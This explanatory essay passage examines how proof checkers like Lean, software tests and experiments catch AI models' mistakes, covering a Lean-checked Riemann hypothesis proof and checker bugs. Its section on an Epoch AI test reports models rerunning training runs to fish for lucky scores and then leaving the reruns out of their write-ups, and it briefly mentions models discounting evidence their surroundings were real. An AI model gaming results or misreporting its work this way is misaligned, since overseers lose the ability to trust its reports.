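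Both models did worse when shown their own failed proof, partly because they tended to copy it. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced the failed proof exactly in 61% of its attempts. Adding the correct error message reversed the decline for Qwen, mostly because it showed that the failed proof used obsolete syntax, but neither model did better than when it started afresh. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may make better use of error messages.

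Lean was still essential when the models started afresh, because it identified which attempts had succeeded. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 64 independent attempts will include at least one correct proof 96% of the time. Without a checker, someone would have to find the correct proof among about 60 wrong ones. A checker can therefore make a system much more reliable even if the model learns nothing from the checker's error messages.

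### When agents write their own tests

Stronger models may gain less from running code. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 real bugs from public software projects, with and without the ability to run the projects' code. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, success rates differed by only 1.25 percentage points between the two conditions, which could be chance. Claude Code also took about half as long when it couldn't run the code.

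The failed repairs suggest a reason. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the agents' own checks before failing the benchmark's official tests. An agent that misunderstands a bug report is likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding, so the wrong repair passes. Only 11% of the failed repairs by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a weaker open model, had passed its own checks, so it usually had evidence that a repair was wrong but couldn't find a better one.

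Tests may still be useful for strong models despite these results. The official tests detected the bad repairs, and an agent that had received the test results could have tried again. Developers also use test results to train models, so the models may already have gained some of the benefit.

A failed test can mislead too. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that the fault may lie in the program, the test, the computer's setup or how someone read the requirement. A model that treats the test as correct may break a working program to make the test pass.

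### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude over months of guided work, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

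Lean rejects a bad step wherever it occurs, and the author can replace that step without starting again. A proof of this length therefore doesn't need the accuracy that LeCun's argument about compounding errors seems to require. If one bad line ruined the proof and nothing caught mistakes, a 90% chance of a correct result would require an error rate of about one in 160 million lines. Alpöge also corrected Claude's course, so Lean was not the only source of correction. None of this correction required a camera, a robot or any measurement of the physical world.

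The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. The formal statement was the right one, taken from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

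*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Lean's own checker accepted all 175,187 files, and a second checker, nanoda, found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and all six checkers that Rubinstein ran accepted it.

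The certificates show that the finished proof is correct, but mathematicians are still working out why the theorem is true. The certificates also don't record how many of Claude's mistakes Lean caught along the way.

### What a checker cannot catch

A proof checker compares a proof with a formal statement, so it can't detect that somebody stated the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of a statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would show up because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem trivially true would be more dangerous, since Lean would accept an easy proof of it.

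Buzzard also looked at 290 of OpenAI's mathematical results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might assume so.

The checker itself can also be wrong. In July 2026, the proof assistant Lean accepted a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. The refutation exploited a bug in Lean's checker, and a second checker, nanoda, also accepted it (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error of this kind after a proof assistant's own checker had missed it.

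Lean's developers responded with checkers designed to have different faults. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction if the set theory behind it is consistent. The developers then produced a version in another programming language, Rust, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close human supervision, so con-leche might share a weakness with Claude's mathematics. But Lean's official checker verified the consistency proof, and third-party checkers also accepted the Riemann proof.

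Most questions have no formal statement to check. Lean can verify a calculation that uses uranium's melting point, but it can't verify the melting point itself, which someone has to supply as an assumption. Checking that figure requires measuring the metal or consulting someone who has.

### Real experiments, misleading reports

Experiments can provide evidence on many research questions that can't be settled by proof. A model can run the experiments, but it still has to interpret the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each. The models had to invent a better way to train language models than a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

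After an adjustment for training speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by adapting earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models had reported better results because they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score.

Reporting only the best score from repeated runs can make a useless method look effective, even though each score is a genuine measurement. Suppose a method does nothing and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models noted in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Anthropic likewise found in September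 2026 that some of its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The Epoch AI test covered one research problem, so it can't establish how often models mislead in this way. But it shows that models with access to experimental results don't always use them to correct their conclusions. A simple outside rule might have helped, such as requiring the models to state the number of runs in advance and report the average.

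Automated reviewers may also catch more of these errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well AI models detect errors in policy research papers, and found that the share detected rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. But a reviewer that reads only the finished paper may have no evidence of reruns the author left out.

### How these checks compare with a car's sensors

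| | Car's sensors | Software tests | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Whatever is in view and the software can interpret | The cases that somebody chose to test | Every step of a formal proof |
| Time to a result | A fraction of a second | Seconds to hours | Seconds to hours |
| Typical failures | Fog, constant bias, misinterpretation | Missing cases, or a misunderstanding shared with the program | A wrong formal statement, or a bug in the checker |
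| Cost of a rejected attempt | The car may already have moved into danger | Another run | Another run |

A car's sensors have broader coverage than tests or formal statements. A camera can record a fallen tree even if no engineer anticipated one, whereas a program's tests check only what somebody wrote them to check. But the camera doesn't supply the right response or register a traffic violation as an error. Tests and formal statements define success, so the feedback they provide is much easier to use within their narrower range.

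Proof checkers are also more consistent than sensors. A working checker returns the same answer every time for the same proof, without the random noise that a Kalman filter has to average out. But a formal statement that expresses the wrong theorem acts like a constant sensor bias, because every checker will accept a valid proof of it on every run.

Checking speed matters less for mathematics than for driving. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, while Rubinstein's check of the short Riemann proof with six checkers took five hours. A car that needed five hours to check its plan would be useless, but five hours is short compared with the 167 years that the Riemann hypothesis had been open. Large proofs also need large computers. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written for Anthropic in 11 days, his machine ran out of memory,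 and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores.

The largest advantage of code and proofs is that failed attempts do little harm. A model can submit 64 wrong proofs and lose only computing time, while a car can't retry a junction after hitting a cyclist. Engineers can give driving software some of the same freedom in a simulator, but in both cases the advantage ends when somebody starts to rely on the result.
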